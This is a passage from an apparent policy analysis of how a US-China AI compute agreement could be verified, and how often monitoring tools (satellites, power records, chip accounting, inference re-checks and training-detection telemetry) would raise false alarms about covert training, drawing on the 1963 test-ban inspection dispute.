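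The argument also depends heavily on the kind of agreement. *Plan A* lets the monitored projects grow. It relies on extra compute for progress and restrains new algorithms, because algorithms would spread to a covert project and compute would not. The covert project therefore stays small compared with the legal ones. *Plan A*'s estimates offer little reassurance about an agreement that freezes AI at a low level, because the same hidden cluster could then be the most powerful AI project in the world. At the useful speed assumed earlier for each chip, 500,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP threshold of the ban that Scher and colleagues propose in under an hour and a half. They would reach the loosest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP, in about two months.

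The paper treats the agreement's collapse as the bigger risk. It puts the chance that the agreement would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040 at about 50%, five times its figure for a successful covert project. One critic calls the new data centers "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the rules lapsed. A false alarm that ended the agreement would restart the race with far more compute than the two countries had when they signed.

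### Deterring a cheater who must never be caught

The argument for patience at declared sites is that a cheater needs secrecy. A state that wants to look compliant can't repeatedly try to defeat a monitoring system, as an openly hostile attacker can, because it is in trouble the first time it is caught. Cankaya takes this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who call such an opponent a covert adversary. Cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the gain. If that loss would be ten times the expected gain, a detection rate just above 10% is enough.

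Random checks can reach that rate cheaply. If a fraction v of the work at a data center breaks the rules, and each check recognizes a violation when it samples one, then n checks will catch at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − v)^n. Cankaya's figures are roughly these:

| Random checks | Chance of catching violations in 1% of the work | Chance of catching violations in 0.1% of the work |
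|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed for a given level of confidence does not depend on the size of the data center. For a fleet of 200,000 chips serving a fairly small model, Cankaya calculates that 100 additional chips could check about 11,000 user requests a day, or one in every 1.6 million. A day without a failed check would show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of the work had broken the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, the same number of checks would take about ten times as many chips.

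All of this assumes that a failed check means cheating. Suppose honest equipment produces a mismatch in 0.1% of checks. Then 3,000 checks a day would flag an innocent operator on 95% of days, as often as error-free equipment would flag an operator whose cheating caused mismatches in 0.1% of checks. Inspectors could not act on every mismatch, but excusing mismatches as malfunctions would weaken deterrence, as noted earlier. One reader of Cankaya's draft argued that a cheater would keep its violations within the normal error rate and rely on inspectors becoming used to ignoring false alarms.

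Counting mismatches over a longer period solves part of the problem. In a month, the honest operator would produce about 90 mismatches, give or take 10. An operator that also hid violations in 0.1% of its work would produce about 180, far too many to be due to chance. One that hid violations in only 0.01% would produce about 99, which inspectors could not distinguish from ordinary variation. An operator planning to cheat could also run faulty equipment during the advance testing that Cankaya proposes, to make the honest error rate look high.

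Sampling therefore deters large or sustained cheating at declared sites better than it deters small violations. It deters least when the potential gain is largest, because a state that expected a decisive lead might think it outweighed any penalty, even if detection were likely. Sampling also covers only the chips that inspectors know about, and Cankaya leaves chip tracking outside the scope of the design. It would help with the building in the inland province only by making declared data centers a bad place to cheat.

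### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals who reject monitoring would still need some way to stop each other from gaining a dangerous lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state threatens to disable any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence, by means ranging from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centers. If every state expects its own bid for dominance to fail, none has much reason to make one. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the world is already approaching such a standoff.

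Mutual sabotage requires very good intelligence. A government that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds, whereas one that promises to retaliate for a nuclear attack can wait until the attack has happened. The government planning sabotage must therefore know roughly how close the project is, and Harack and colleagues say outsiders cannot reliably get that sort of information. The RAND researcher mentioned earlier, who saw no obvious threshold for an attack, has a similar doubt. A state that misjudges a rival's progress may sabotage an ordinary commercial model or miss the dangerous one. If China fears sabotage, it also has good reason not to answer questions about a building, since an answer might help the United States choose a target.

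Defenders of the idea could reply that intelligence agencies see more than academic researchers do. An agency that has hacked a lab's internal messages may know in detail what progress the lab has made. It might also prefer a cyberattack, which would do less damage than a missile if the suspicion proved wrong. But the quality of secret intelligence is hard to judge from outside, and a government that has hacked one lab may know nothing about another.

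An agreement would not necessarily remove the threat of sabotage either. *Plan A* includes its own deterrent, called mutually assured compute destruction, partly to address the worry about dry tinder. Under any such arrangement, a list of declared data centers could also serve as a list of targets. Monitoring adds a way to ask questions before using force, which MAIM alone lacks.

### The accusations of 2026

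The United States and China have already had a serious dispute over how a Chinese model was built, and no compute agreement was in force at the time. On July 22, 2026, American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

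In a separate allegation, a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the official's account (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The chips were restricted GB300s, allegedly used outside China, according to Li (2026) in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*.

As of July, no public finding had settled either allegation. Researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation, and some noted Kimi K3's own technical innovations. China rejected the accusations and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). The US Commerce Department was still investigating the allegation about chips. The officials may have been right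 on both counts, but outsiders had no way to check.

The two governments moved quickly from suspicion to threats. Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) reported that Bessent warned of sanctions and that Beijing was considering whether to restrict foreign access to Chinese models. One analyst thought that retaliation could prevent both the AI dialogue and the September meeting between Trump and Xi, but both went ahead. The episode supports the claim that rivals accuse each other even without a treaty, but it also suggests that they can tolerate an unresolved accusation when there is no treaty to lose.

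A compute agreement would have helped with only half of this dispute. If the overseas data center had been a declared site with monitors, its records might have shown whether Moonshot trained there. Counting chips would not have settled the distillation claim, because a company can collect a rival model's answers without using an unusual amount of compute. Investigators would need Anthropic's records of who had used its model, and probably Moonshot's training data, to check that claim.

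The chip dispute continued on November 23, when the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List of firms that face trade restrictions, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. The Singapore-based company was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and C4ADS had reported that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Officials can list a company without proving a violation in court, so the listing does not prove that Megaspeed committed one.

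### When secrecy becomes a breach

Rhodium Group describes the Commerce Department's November restriction on chips rented in overseas data centers as closing a loophole. Some of the conduct officials complained about in July may therefore have been legal then. The same conduct could violate the new rule, although it would be no more dangerous than before.

The best objection to the case for monitoring is that a compute agreement would change the meaning of secrecy far more widely. China can now build a data center in an inland province without telling Washington, and although the United States may worry, China has broken no promise. Under an agreement that required declarations, an undeclared data center would be a breach even if its chips only ran an online shop. Refusing an inspection could also be a breach. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could define a refusal to cooperate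 as a procedural violation, or presume that it indicates a substantive one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. An innocent state might then break the agreement by protecting its military or commercial secrets.

An agreement could also make it difficult for the president to quietly set aside the analyst's report. Opponents in Congress could ask why the president had let an apparent breach pass, and doing nothing might look like permission to cheat. Monitoring could therefore reduce the number of suspicions between the two countries while making each remaining one harder to ignore.

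Daley proposes agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond, beginning with measures such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. An accuser would then have options short of an attack, but it would also come under pressure to use them, even if the suspect building later turned out to be a chemical plant.

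## The case that political judgment matters more than detection

A third view focuses on the officials who receive evidence from satellites and power meters. They decide whether it amounts to a violation, whether to say so in public, and what to do next. On this view, the same image of the building in the inland province could be filed away or cited in a presidential speech, depending on who governs and what they want from the agreement.

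### After detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist at RAND who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked the central question in the title of a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" The United States was then negotiating a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union, and most of the debate was about how to detect secret tests. Iklé (1960) had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a cheater only if the cheater expects the consequences to outweigh the gains.

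*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarizes Iklé's doubts about the possible responses to a violation. Sanctions would impress a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and they would be hard to sustain, because people around the world soon forget the violation and the injured country may not want to jeopardize its other policies. If the injured country merely restores the military balance, a violator that gets caught is no worse off than if it had never signed the agreement. Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to go further, and to show in advance that it would accept higher military spending and a more intense arms competition.

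Iklé worried that governments would do too little about real violations. If they usually do, most false alarms about covert training would come to nothing as well. But his remedy would be dangerous after a false alarm. He thought a violation should remove any doubt that the cheater was hostile and lead the injured country to give up on negotiated restraint. A government that followed this advice would do the same after mistaking a chemical plant for a data center.

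Governments have sometimes detected a violation and kept quiet. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) uses declassified documents to study how American leaders handled breaches of rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. The leaders obscured a breach when they thought the violator's progress was irreversible and would lead other states to break the rules too. Otherwise, they shared what they knew to reassure other states and organize punishment.

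American officials defined adequate verification by the response it would allow. According to The New Atlantis (2010), the nearest thing to an official test comes from the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and Secretary of State James Baker. The United States must detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond effectively and deny the cheater the benefit. Baker added that it should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. By this test, fairly poor sensors would be adequate against a covert project that needed ten years to become dangerous, but even excellent ones might not be if it needed only a month.

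### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban negotiations that prompted Iklé's article nearly succeeded in 1963 but failed, in part over the number of on-site inspections. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so dozens of tremors in the Soviet Union would go unidentified each year. Almost all of them would presumably be earthquakes, and therefore false alarms. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some of them.

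In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained how Washington had arrived at its early inspection figures. It wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 tremors a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists expected more, and Dean would have gone up to 20 inspections for 100 tremors. The estimates of 60 and 100 came from seismology, but seismology could not show that one in five was the right proportion to inspect. The rule would also have left four out of five alarms unexplained, which Washington was evidently willing to accept.

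In November 1962, Dean lowered his demand to between eight and ten inspections, citing progress in Vela, an American research program on detecting tests. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected any scientific ratio and read out a memorandum in which Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, set a maximum of two or three.

Khrushchev's number, two or three inspections a year, had even less to do with seismology. He thought inspections unnecessary and offered them only for the sake of an agreement, according to the notes to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). He feared espionage. "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom," he said, as quoted in Time's *Russia*. The American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, reported in July 1962 that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. Thompson added,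 in a cable reproduced in a U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*, that Khrushchev probably cared even more about hiding how weak he was.

A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made things worse. Khrushchev believed Dean had told Kuznetsov that the United States might accept two to four, but Dean denied saying this. A Soviet official later told the American editor Norman Cousins that Khrushchev had expected three to satisfy the United States completely, and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. Cousins's account is in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor of the Saturday Review*.

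American officials disagreed about how many inspections to demand before Washington settled on seven. On February 6, 1963, William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told CIA director John McCone to expect 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year, and said that other intelligence might explain as many as half. The official demand was still ten inspections, but Foster thought six would be enough, according to McCone's notes in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Twelve days later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that there would be about 60 suspicious tremors and that "6 or 8 to 10" inspections would be enough, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963).

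A rough calculation shows how much four extra inspections would have raised the chance of finding a test. It assumes that inspectors choose among the unidentified tremors at random and always recognize a test site. The six-test rows reflect a claim in McCone's notes that a new fusion weapon would take six or eight tests to develop. The lower number of tremors is Foster's 50 after other intelligence has explained half.

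| Unidentified tremors | Secret tests among them | Chance that 3 inspections find one | Chance that 7 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 60 | 6 | 28% | 54% |
| 25 | 1 | 12% | 28% |
| 25 | 6 | 58% | 90% |

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but a seismologist can't calculate what chance of detection is enough, because that depends on how much harm a few secret tests would do. Foster thought the Soviets might be able to hide one or a few tests, but not a meaningful series. McCone had heard Foster's estimates but concluded that careful planning could hide such a series.

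Agreeing on a number would not have settled the matter either, because the two sides had not agreed on what an inspection would involve. An American delegate recalled in the United Nations record of the Geneva talks that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had asked "the number of what?" Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and the procedures afterward, and the Western governments wanted the reverse. In a joint letter that April, Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". They suggested a quota covering several years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer. The treaty the three governments signed on August 5 left out underground tests, the only kind that would have needed inspections,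 according to another U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*.

The dispute therefore prevented a complete ban, but it did not bring the two sides closer to war. The dispute is an imperfect guide to a compute agreement because no ban was in force, so an unexplained tremor was not yet grounds for an accusation. Most American officials also thought they could tolerate a few secret tests, whereas a government that expected covert training to give its rival a decisive lead would find it harder to let four out of five alarms go.

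### Domestic opponents or real secrets

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, explains this history mainly by what the participants wanted. Governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want the underlying agreement and think the checks will not be too burdensome. Opponents of arms control make the real difficulties of verification worse in order to block a deal. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later test negotiations, similarly concludes that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties of American monitoring as a fatal flaw.

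If Gallagher is right, the danger of a false alarm depends heavily on domestic politics. A senator who opposes the compute agreement for other reasons has a strong incentive to call the building a secret training site, while a president who wants to keep the agreement will be inclined to believe that it is a chemical plant.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) disagree in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, arguing that domestic politics is difficult only because states have real secrets and therefore refuse monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. In their model, two states can make a deal only if some level of monitoring reveals enough that the monitored state would not benefit from arming secretly, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

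The first condition becomes stricter as the stakes rise. Suppose a secret program costs 1 unit a month and has a 5% chance of succeeding each month, and that success is worth 100 units more than the punishment for cheating. (These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores future discounting.) A month of cheating is then worth 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4 units. If the cheater would lose a reward of 20 units when discovered, the monthly chance of discovery must be at least 4/20 = 20% to deter cheating. In the model, a successful program reveals itself, which provides 5 of those 20 percentage points, so monitoring must catch about 16% of the efforts that have not yet succeeded. If success were worth 400 units, monitoring would have to catch about 95%. The other side will therefore need more access when a covert AI project seems more decisive, and that access may expose more secrets.

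Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm, but they note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain because a state that complied might still be punished. If false alarms made an honest state lose its reward in 10% of months, cheating would have to raise the monthly chance of losing it to 30% for the deal to hold. In the first example, monitoring would then have to catch about 26% of unfinished efforts instead of 16%. In the second, even perfect monitoring would not be enough.

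Historical cases show that a state may refuse inspection to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because its stocks of some war materials had fallen to a "dangerously low level" and other countries did not know. Thompson suspected that Khrushchev had a similar motive, and Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect its ruler from overthrow.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between access and secrecy. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided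 by then that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to cover up waste and incompetence. This supports Gallagher's argument, because it means that how much an inspection would harm security was partly a matter of opinion.

### How doubt can feed on itself

Daley combines the two explanations into a loop. Monitoring can expose secrets, such as which facilities do national-security work, and the rival can store the data and analyze it years later with stronger AI. The inspected state therefore restricts access, which leaves the other side in doubt. Politicians and agencies whose consent the agreement needs then cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, so the inspected state becomes more afraid of spying and the loop repeats.

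In the case of the building, China might offer power readings from outside the fence but keep inspectors out, because the building is a chemical plant that supplies the army. A senator points out that such a plant would be a good place to hide servers, since its ordinary electricity use would mask theirs. The president asks for entry. Chinese officials now suspect that the Americans are interested in the plant for other reasons, and they stop providing even the power readings, so the analyst knows less than when she started, although no one has lied.

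The doubts in such a dispute may be genuine. Daley gives the example of muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The physics was sound, but how hard this was in practice depended on the geology, the construction and how well the cavity contained the explosion. Opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that made evasion easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. The possibility of training one model across many small data centers could raise a similar dispute over limits on compute.

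Daley proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test such doubts, using threat models agreed in advance, before anyone can use them for political ends. An international Group of Scientific Experts did joint work of this kind for two decades, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later drew on it. He concedes that there will not be that much time with AI.

The 1963 record supports only part of the loop. Khrushchev's fear of spying led him to withdraw access, but the United States loosened its standard over time, from about twenty inspections to seven. Daley's argument is also about why governments fail to reach or keep an agreement, and it gives no particular reason to expect an attack.

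### What better data can settle

Washington was able to lower its demand partly because the science improved. Foster told other officials that findings from Vela and the Air Force's monitoring service offered some hope of changing the American position, according to a memorandum quoted by the Hoover Institution. In the table above, reducing the unidentified tremors from 60 to 25 raises the chance of catching a six-test series with three inspections from 28% to 58%. Adding four inspections alone raises it to 54%. Better identification could therefore have helped about as much as the four extra inspections that the two governments could not agree on.

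Coe and Vaynman describe a similar change in missile monitoring. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors.

Daley accepts that evidence limits what governments can plausibly say. A president can tolerate a 10% chance that the building is a covert site. But once inspectors have found vats and pipes inside, a senator who still calls it a data center will persuade very few people. Political judgment therefore has more influence over alarms that stay ambiguous than over those a single visit would settle.

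The third view is also too flexible to predict much by itself. Whether a government ignores an alarm or retaliates, its response can be explained afterward by its leaders' judgment of whether the agreement was worth keeping. To be useful, the view needs a way to tell beforehand which governments will tolerate doubt.

### Four questions that divide the three views

Most of the disagreement among the three views comes down to four questions.

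1. How often would alarms be false? Supporters of monitoring expect overlapping checks to explain most innocent sites. The pessimistic view needs only a few alarms to survive those checks and reach a president, while on the third view it matters more which alarms officials choose to pursue.

2. Do false alarms escalate? The spiral model predicts that each side's precautions will confirm the other's fears. Iklé expected governments to look for reasons to do nothing.

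3. Can an accused state clear itself in time? This depends on how fast inspectors could get into a building and how long the accuser is willing to wait. It also depends on whether the accused can show them enough without giving away secrets, and whether the accuser's domestic opponents would accept the result.

4. Do rivals fear a secret AI lead enough to act on weak evidence? The pessimistic case depends most on this one. If a covert project would be about as serious as a few secret nuclear tests, a president can afford to leave many alarms unexplained. If it could decide the whole rivalry, even a 4% chance that the building is a training site might seem too high.

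## How often an alarm about covert training would be false

No country has run a compute agreement, so there is no record of how often its alarms would be false. Researchers have tested some of the instruments, mostly on single chips or simulated data, and they have rough counts of the buildings that an intelligence agency would have to sort through. But the share of alarms that are false would depend as much on how common cheating is, which nobody knows, as on how good the instruments are. If cheating is rare, most alarms from even a good instrument will be false.

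### How many buildings could pass for a covert site

The building in the inland province draws about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents need. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim (2023) that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than that. The range is a 70% confidence interval and probably too low, because it misses Chinese facilities and data centers that companies run for their own use. The estimate for data centers above 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100-equivalents, is 10,000 to 30,000.

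Many data centers have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that analysts are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centers from other data centers in satellite images, and may also struggle to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that help identify an AI data center from above: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. A large bank's data center could have all three. An agreement could prevent much of this confusion by requiring states to declare every large data center, whatever its chips are for.

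Even with declarations, some industrial sites would still look like covert data centers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, more than seven times the power of the analyst's building. Smaller look-alikes are too numerous to list. Packaged air-conditioning units like those that cool a container of 100 H100s sit on 43% of American commercial buildings, and the country has millions of electricity customers with loads of around 0.1 megawatts.

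For the main published test of whether satellites can pick out data centers, Joshua Clymer (2025) built a classifier, a program that sorts sites into categories. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. They do not give the sample size or the false-positive rate, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the sample contained 20 large sites, a perfect score would still be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 86%. The false-positive rate matters because a program that flagged every building would also find every data center. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

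### Why most first alarms would be false

In the absence of a measured false-positive rate, invented numbers can show what is at stake. Suppose the analyst's agency examines 1,000 buildings of about the right size, and exactly one is a covert training site. Its satellite check flags a covert site 90% of the time and an innocent building 2% of the time. On average, the agency will flag 0.9 covert sites and 999 × 0.02 = 19.98 innocent buildings. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged building is covert is

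0.9 / (0.9 + 19.98) ≈ 4%.

A flagged building is about 98% likely to be innocent, but an official who hears that the check "is wrong about only 2% of innocent buildings" could easily conclude that it is 98% likely to be guilty.

A second check helps greatly if it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. Each alarm multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 22 after the first alarm, and reach about 2 to 1 after the second, a probability of 67%.

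These figures are for a case in which somebody is definitely cheating. The probabilities fall sharply if the agency thinks there is only a 10% chance that any covert site exists. They also fall if a lower compute limit means the agency has to search 30,000 buildings instead of 1,000.

| Situation before any alarm | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One covert site among 1,000 buildings | 4% | 67% | 99% |
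| 10% chance of one covert site among 1,000 | 0.4% | 17% | 90% |
| One covert site among 30,000 buildings | 0.15% | 6% | 75% |

The last row is based on the optimistic assumption that the checks work as well on small sites as on large ones. The four sites that Clymer's classifier missed suggest that the checks work less well on small sites.

The president's break-even belief was 4% in the simplest version of the calculation and 24% once it included a 10% risk of war. If one of the 1,000 buildings is known to be covert, a single alarm is enough to bring the president's belief to the lower threshold, and two alarms raise it well above the higher one. If the agency doubts that any covert site exists, the president's belief after two alarms is 17%, still below 24%.

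That initial 10% is a judgment about what the rival government intends, and no sensor can measure it. Two analysts could see the same pair of alarms and reach 67% and 17% without either making a mistake. This supports the view that political judgment matters more than detection, at least until the agency has a third independent check.

Most false alarms of this kind would probably come early in an agreement. A chemical plant that looks like a data center will look like one in every satellite pass, so a second image adds little evidence. But once the agency has identified the plant, it can take the building off the list. In the example, the two governments would have about 20 awkward conversations in the first year, and later alarms would come mainly from new or converted buildings.

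### When the checks share an error

The rise from 4% to 67% depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If the second check is the power record, it might flag only 2% of innocent buildings overall but half of those the satellite check has already flagged, because buildings with large cooling towers tend to contain machinery that runs all night. About 10 innocent buildings would then fail both checks, instead of 0.4, and a building flagged twice would have a 7.5% chance of being covert.

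| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats | If one site is certainly covert | If there is a 10% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 67% | 17% |
| 10% | 29% | 4% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 4% | 0.4% |

More sensors of the same kind may not help. If ten of the 1,000 buildings resemble a data center so closely that they trigger every remote sensor, they will stay on the list however many sensors the agency adds. The chance that a building flagged by every sensor contains a covert data center can never exceed 1 in 11, or 9%. To do better, the agency would need a different kind of evidence, such as an employee's account or a look inside.

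Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent. This is reasonable when judging whether a covert site will escape notice, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. It is less convincing when judging false alarms at industrial sites. No one has measured how often the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe would fail together, since many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested.

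### Chips missing from the accounts

An alarm can also come from records of who owns AI chips. Of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, there are about 4.5 million that Epoch AI has not traced to an owner. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, about 1.12 million of these are in the category for China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. The large data centers that Epoch AI has identified hold only about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%.

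An accounting error of 1% in the world total would leave a gap of about 200,000 chips, enough to fill 20 buildings like the one in the inland province. Companies throw away broken chips without recording it, leave spares in warehouses, and, when they go bankrupt, sell their servers to buyers who keep poor records. Even if investigators found 98.5% of existing chips, as *Plan A* expects, about 300,000 of today's chips would still be missing.

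Some owners would also have reasons other than covert training not to declare their chips. A Chinese company that bought smuggled chips before the agreement might fear that declaring them would expose its suppliers. Epoch AI's estimate of how many smuggled chips had reached China is uncertain by more than the size of the whole covert project in *Plan A*.

A gap in a country's chip accounts is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose a gap of 200,000 chips would appear in every country that was cheating and in 95% of those that were not. Finding one would multiply the odds of cheating by only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. The gap is more useful as an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, which is how Koopmanschap and Barten use it. But a rival may treat the limit as an estimate, as governments did with Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons, and demand proof of what happened to chips that may never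 have existed.

Missing new chips would be more informative. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, ordinary errors would be small, and a missing shipment of 5,000 would stand out. The accounts would become more accurate as older chips wore out, so they would be least accurate in the first years of an agreement, when the agency would also be working through its list of suspicious buildings.

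### Honest mismatches at declared data centers

At a declared data center, inspectors can rerun a sample of the work and compare the results. The comparison is not simple, because the same AI computation often gives different answers when repeated. This happens because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it first adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00. The same thing happens when it adds the second 0.004, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

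AI chips divide long sums among many small processors. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that the order of the additions can change with the chip model, the software version, and the number of requests the system is handling at once. In some AI models, other users' requests also affect which parts of the network process a given word. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which researchers sent a Qwen language model the same request 1,000 times, with its deliberate randomness turned off, and received 80 different answers.

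Inspectors can remove much of this variation by giving their own copy of the model the same random seed, the number that determines its random choices. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces, then matched. But inspectors who required a perfect match would still flag honest operators. If exactly 98% of tokens matched and the errors were independent, only 0.2% of honest 300-token answers would match throughout (0.98^300), so almost every check of such an answer would produce a false alarm.

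One solution is to make repeated computations give identical results. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) describes 44 kinds of calculation that gave identical results each time they ran on a single machine, but warns against assuming the same of other hardware. Cankaya points to a system called Verde that gets identical results from different Nvidia chips by fixing the order of operations and using higher-precision arithmetic. That arithmetic is slower, so operators might object to using it for all their work.

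The other solution is to tolerate small differences, but the false-alarm rate then depends heavily on the rule for deciding which differences are acceptable. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) tested several rules on small programs that run on AI chips. One rule flagged 97% of the correct runs from vLLM, a widely used system for running language models. The paper's own method flagged none of 3,960 correct runs. The paper was looking for programming errors, but inspectors looking for treaty violations would face the same choice.

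Even with a well-chosen tolerance, the two governments would have to decide which software differences to accept. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold by measuring how much honest systems differ from one another. For one model, an honest system that used different software differed from the reference about as much as a system with a compressed working memory, one of the changes the test was meant to catch. They left that software out of their main results and say that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable. Under a compute agreement, the parties would need a list of approved software, and an operator that installed an update before it was approved might fail the test without having broken any limit on training.

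Companies also make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made its models answer English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. They also report that some companies offering the Kimi K2 model matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of its behavior. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) present a related test to detect stolen models leaving a data center, and they expect it to flag bugs as well as malice. An alarm caused by a bug would correctly show that the operator was not running what it had declared, but it would be a mistake to treat that as evidence of covert training.

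A chip can produce a wrong number and keep running without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) identifies rounding and faults in the checking system itself as two sources of false positives in one common way of checking for it. Faults in the checking system are especially awkward under an agreement, because the false alarm against the operator would come from the inspectors' own equipment.

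Cankaya's design tries to limit this problem by running the same work on at least three computers, one trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. The computers release a result only if they agree, and a disagreement triggers an investigation. The inspected state might suspect that a fault was deliberate, because a device can leak a little information by failing at a chosen moment. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults to accept before anyone becomes suspicious. The rules are stricter for missing data. An operator that cannot produce the records behind a sampled piece of work fails the check outright, so an honest operator with a broken disk could fail.

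### Ordinary work that looks like training

Inspectors could also watch how a chip or a building behaves and judge whether it is training a model or doing something else, such as answering users' questions. Several papers from 2026 measured how often such judgments are wrong.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings built into Nvidia chips, including power use, temperature and memory use. In about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, it recognized 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. When it flagged work as training, it was right about 97% of the time.

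That last figure would be very different under an agreement. Training made up 62% of the runs in the experiment. If only one workload in 1,000 at a declared data center were covert training, only 3% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates. Rahman and Tajdari also report near-perfect accuracy in a separate comparison on undisguised work, so the false-positive rate for honest operators may be lower than 3.06%. But even a rate of 0.3% would produce three false alarms for every real one.

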